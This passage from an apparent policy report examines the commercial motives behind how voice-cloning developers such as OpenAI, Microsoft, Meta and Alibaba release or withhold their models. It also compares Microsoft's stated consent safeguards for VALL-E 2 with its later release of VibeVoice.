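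### Commercial motives

Each form of release can benefit the developer as well as the public. OpenAI's restrictions make it harder for strangers to misuse custom voices, but they also direct large customers to its sales team. Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 private while selling access to its hosted cloning feature. Publicity may be another motive. Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release* pointed out that OpenAI had used similar warnings before to draw attention to how good its products were.

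Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox is harder to explain by sales. The Stack noted that it came despite the chief executive's commitment to open-source AI. A few months earlier, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked soon after the company offered them to researchers, and two US senators wrote to Meta about the risks. Meta did not give the leak as a reason for withholding Voicebox, but the leak may have made the company more cautious.

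Developers also benefit from publishing. University researchers gain citations and a reputation, and a small company can show customers what its engineers can do. The research-only licence planned for AudioCALM would let outsiders study the model while presumably leaving Alibaba free to sell it. Companies that license offline engines defend the practice and also earn fees from it.

A commercial motive does not make an argument wrong. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive led to a developer's decision, but they can check whether its later actions fit the reasons it gave. Microsoft's *VALL-E 2* (2024) states that a version for real-world use should include a way to ensure that speakers approve the use of their voices. Fourteen months later, Microsoft published VibeVoice, which anyone could download and use to clone a voice, and relied on a written rule to ensure the speaker's consent.
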